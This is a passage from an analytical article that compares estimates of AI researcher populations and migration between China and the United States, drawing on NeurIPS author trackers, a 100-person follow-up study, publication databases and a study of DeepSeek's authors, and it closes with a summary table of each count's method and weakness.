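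The larger share for other countries suggests that Ma and Yang's 41% could be a few points too high, perhaps because authors in Europe and elsewhere are less likely to have complete profiles. That would also help explain why *The Economist* found that 51% of authors had started out in China, while Ma and Yang found 57%. Reweighting Ma and Yang's sample to match the first authors' workplaces lowers the 57% to about 54%, which closes half the gap.

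*The Economist*'s trend is less reliable than its 2025 result because its 2019 starting point probably came from MacroPolo, which had sampled authors in any position on a paper. City AM reports that the share of researchers who began in China was 29% in 2019 and that the share of Chinese graduates who stayed has more than doubled since then, to nearly 70%. MacroPolo's 2019 figures, 29% and 34%, are consistent with both statements.

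City AM also reports that around three-fifths of the researchers with Chinese first degrees continued their studies in China. Even if all of them stayed, they would make up only 60 percentage points of the 70% who now work in China, so at least a quarter of the other two-fifths must work there too. Some of those people may never have gone to graduate school. But MacroPolo found that only 10% of Chinese graduates of American programmes had gone back by 2019, so returning from abroad may have become more common. More graduate study at home probably isn't the whole reason retention rose.

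According to City AM, nearly half of China's AI researchers are still in education, compared with around 30% in the West. If the gap were as wide in Ma and Yang's sample, the United States would have more researchers with jobs than China. But City AM doesn't name the dataset behind these percentages, and they may describe a much wider population than NeurIPS authors.

### Following the same 100 people

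Sheehan and Zhuang found no exodus of Chinese researchers from the United States, though a falling American share can give that impression. They checked where the 100 Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions in MacroPolo's 2019 sample were working in late 2025. Eighty-seven were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were at institutions in other countries.

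That is close to the historical pattern, in which around 90% of Chinese researchers who came for doctorates stayed long term. With only 100 people, the true share who went to China could be from about 6% to 17%. Sheehan and Zhuang also report institutions rather than locations, so someone who moved from an American university to Microsoft's Beijing laboratory might count as having stayed.

Sheehan and Zhuang studied what happened to people who were already in the United States, while Ma and Yang studied where a new and much larger group of authors worked, so both results can be right.

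NeurIPS 2019 had some 5,400 authors, so the 100 people represent about 800. If a tenth of them went to China, that is about 80 people. If Ma and Yang's shares hold for all authors, the number of NeurIPS authors working in China rose from under 600 to about 10,400 over the same six years. Those 80 would account for less than 1% of the increase, even if all of them still published at the conference. People who came to the United States after 2019 and then left for China would add to that, but Sheehan and Zhuang's sample doesn't include them.

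The number of Chinese-origin authors in the United States also grew, from about 800 to about 3,100. Even if everyone who stayed had a paper at NeurIPS 2025, they would make up less than a quarter of the 3,100, so most of that group is new to the conference. But the pool in China grew faster, and the share of Chinese-origin authors who were in the United States fell from 56% to 21%. The American share can therefore drop sharply even when few people leave and many more join those who stayed.

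Sheehan and Zhuang caution that more of China's best researchers seem to be staying home in the first place, which Ma and Yang also found.

Their follow-up has an advantage over a conference count because it includes people even if they stop publishing. Many of the 87 moved from universities to companies during the six years. By 2025, 41 worked for American companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or doing postdoctoral research. More than half of those at companies worked for Google, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia or Tesla. If some of them stopped publishing when they moved to companies, the American total at NeurIPS would have fallen without anyone leaving the country.

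The ten who went to China were unusually influential. Two, including Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI, founded companies, two took leading roles at large technology firms, and five became professors at top universities. Losing 10% of the people could mean losing more than 10% of the research or business leadership, though ten people are too few to measure that.

Recent arrivals may turn out differently from the 2019 group. *China AI Atlas*, a web project that infers graduation years from OpenReview profiles, puts 164 of its researchers in the doctoral class of 2015 and 1,480 in the class of 2025. Many of the recent graduates who studied abroad are still in postdoctoral posts or first jobs, so it's too early to count them as settled there.

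### Publications, models and online profiles

Digital Science counts researchers in Dimensions, its database of publications, so its population isn't limited to one conference. *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025) gives a figure of 30,000 active AI researchers in China, based on data up to 2024. By November 2026, 凤凰网 was citing Digital Science totals of 51,000 for China and 14,000 for the United States. Some of the 70% increase for China may be real, but a new definition or better coverage could also have contributed. It's hard to tell because Ellis doesn't define "active".

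China's lead is probably bigger here partly because Dimensions includes work that would never get into NeurIPS. In 2024, China published as many AI papers as the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union combined, according to Ellis, and 156 Chinese institutions published more than 50 each. Counting only papers accepted at a selective conference removes much of that advantage. But the difference shouldn't all be put down to quality, because Ellis also reports that China receives over 40% of the world's citations to AI research.

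Digital Science's total of 14,000 for the United States is implausibly low as a count of everyone doing AI research there. Ma and Yang's shares imply that about 8,800 authors at one year's NeurIPS conference were in the United States, equal to 63% of that total. The equivalent figure for China is 20%. Digital Science must define "active" fairly strictly, or be missing many American researchers, or both.

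Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a US total almost 16 times as large as Carnegie's. It uses data from Zeki, a talent analytics firm that identifies people through research papers, data repositories and new AI models. Zeki found 220,520 "top AI authors and inventors" in the United States in 2025, followed by 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany. The dataset leaves out people in China, so it shows a US lead only over the other countries it covers.

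Zeki's population and Ma and Yang's differ most clearly for India and South Korea. Zeki counts eight times as many people in India as in South Korea (5,960), while Ma and Yang's sample has 487 people in South Korea and fewer than 271 in India. Education helps explain this, since 42.5% of the people Zeki counts in South Korea have doctorates, compared with 18.5% of those in India. India appears to have many people who build things with AI and relatively few who publish at the top conferences. India also leads the AI Index's comparison of AI skills on LinkedIn, with a score of 3.0 (ThePrint, 2026), but that comparison is an even weaker measure of elite research than Zeki's count.

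Zeki's migration figures include dates, which Ma and Yang's lack. The American net gain fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. These are 12-month averages, and the 2025 values are all multiples of one twelfth, so they are almost certainly people per month. If so, the United States gained about 3,900 people in the peak year and 312 in 2025.

But Zeki's figures seem to leave out moves between China and the 21 countries in its dataset, which matter most for a comparison with China. For 2025, the net flows of all 21 countries add up to +0.33, or about four people in the year. The total should be close to zero if Zeki counted only moves among those countries. If the figures included many arrivals from China, the total should be well above zero, unless they also included about as many departures to China or other countries outside the dataset.

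Stanford HAI also reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, including 80% in the last year. The one-year figure calls for some caution because people often update their public profiles months after they move.

*Technical Tiers* (2025), a study by the European think tank Interface, covers workers rather than researchers. It starts from 659 million people in a database that the company Revelio Labs built largely from public professional profiles, and identifies about 1.6 million of them as AI talent. Its main contribution is to divide this talent pool into people in non-technical roles, software and data professionals, and specialists who work directly with deep learning.

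Interface describes a pool of 1.6 million, but it classified only a random sample of 1,000 profiles from each of 31 countries, using the AI model Llama 3.1 70B to assign each profile to a group. South Korea had the highest share of deep learning specialists (27%), followed by Israel (23%) and Japan (20%). The 31 countries are India and members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. China isn't among them.

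The model correctly classified 80% of a test set of 100 profiles that people had classified by hand. That is accurate enough for a rough picture, but errors can distort small groups. If the model is equally accurate for all three groups and its mistakes are split evenly between the two wrong answers, a true specialist share of p will produce a reported share of 0.8p + 0.1(1 − p). A reported share of 27% would then correspond to a true share of 24%, and a reported 20% to only 14%. The ranking of countries would stay the same, but the reported shares would be too high and the gaps between countries too small.

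Interface, like Ma and Yang, assumes that people come from the country where they earned their first degree, and its data also help to test that assumption. It reports that international students make up 4% of undergraduates in the United States, compared with 18% in the United Kingdom and as many as 28% in Australia and New Zealand. If the American figure also applied to future AI researchers, about 55 of the 1,369 people whom Ma and Yang classify as American by origin would have come from abroad. The real number is probably higher, because foreign students are more likely to choose technical subjects.

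### The people behind DeepSeek

Some of the most important AI research doesn't appear at conferences, so it makes sense to count a company's researchers directly. In *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution (2026) studied the 356 people named as authors on seven papers by DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company. They found affiliations for 271, of whom 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded career at Chinese institutions.

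As with the authors missing from NeurIPS, the other 85 authors could change the result. The share would be 65% if all of them had always worked in China and 41% if none had, so the claim that over half of DeepSeek's researchers have never had an affiliation outside China is probably true but not certain. A recorded career may also omit study abroad that didn't lead to a publication.

Of the DeepSeek authors who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China. Johnston and Zegart treat this as evidence that the United States struggles to keep the researchers it trains. But their sample includes only people who worked on a Chinese company's papers and leaves out researchers who stayed at Google or MIT, so most of those in it who had been abroad were bound to have returned. Sheehan and Zhuang's 10% is a much better estimate of how many people leave, because they chose their sample before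 knowing where anyone would go.

The study is better evidence that a leading laboratory can recruit largely from people trained at home. Ten of the 31 authors who appear on all seven papers had only Chinese affiliations. The 80 authors with an American affiliation at any point averaged 4,108 citations, so experience in the United States still seems to go with more influential work, though these authors may just be older.

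Such teams can be junior, judging by citation counts. Stanford HAI's *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base*, the first edition of the study, found a median of 249 citations among 211 DeepSeek contributors. The 265 authors credited on OpenAI's document about its o1 model averaged 4,403, but their median was only 338, so a few highly cited people account for most of the difference in averages. A count of elite researchers based on these teams, like one based on NeurIPS, includes many people near the start of their careers.

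### Is it the only longitudinal study?

Years before Ma and Yang's edition, MacroPolo's *The Talent* criticized most attempts to map AI talent for capturing a single moment and ignoring differences in skill. Repeating the NeurIPS count partly addresses both criticisms. Ma and Yang describe their study as the only continuous, longitudinal one of elite AI talent in the past six years.

The NeurIPS trackers are repeated cross-sections, since each one samples new people. Sheehan and Zhuang's study is a small panel, meaning that it follows the same people. It starts from the tracker's data and covers the six years in question, 2019 to 2025. It had been on the Carnegie Endowment's website for nine months when Ma and Yang published. It fits the word "longitudinal" better than the trackers do, though it isn't continuous either, because it has only two observations per person.

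Other long series exist if repeated cross-sections count. Digital Science's data go back to 2000. Zeki's run from 2010 to 2025 and include people's moves between countries. TMTPost's *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (2025) describes a report by an office of the United Nations Industrial Development Organization and the company Dongbi Data, which covers AI research from 2015 to 2024. Ma and Yang could reply that the people in these datasets aren't elite, although Zeki describes the authors and inventors in its data as "top".

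A narrower claim would be easier to defend: among these studies, only the tracker has repeatedly sampled authors in both China and the United States from one selective conference and traced them from first degree to workplace. Ma and Yang could also make the original claim true by looking up the same 10,280 people again in 2028, including those who no longer publish at NeurIPS.

| Count | Population | Method | Result | Main weakness |
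|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Yang | NeurIPS 2025 authors | 10,280 people with full career histories | 41% in China, 34% in the US | 60% of authors missing |
| *The Economist* | NeurIPS 2025 first authors | One person per paper | 2,152 in China, 1,810 in the US | Few senior researchers |
| Sheehan and Zhuang | Chinese-origin researchers at US institutions in 2019 | Same 100 people looked up in 2025 | 87 stayed, 10 went to China | Small sample, no later arrivals |
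| Digital Science | Active AI researchers | Publication database | 51,000 in China, 14,000 in the US | Unclear meaning of "active" |
| Interface | AI workers in 31 countries | AI model sorted 1,000 profiles per country | Specialists are 27% of South Korea's AI workers | No China, 80% accuracy |
| Zeki, in Stanford HAI | AI authors and inventors | Papers, data repositories and models | 220,520 in the US | No China |
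| Hoover Institution | Authors of seven DeepSeek papers | Affiliation histories | 145 of 271 only ever at Chinese institutions | One company, so no measure of return rates |
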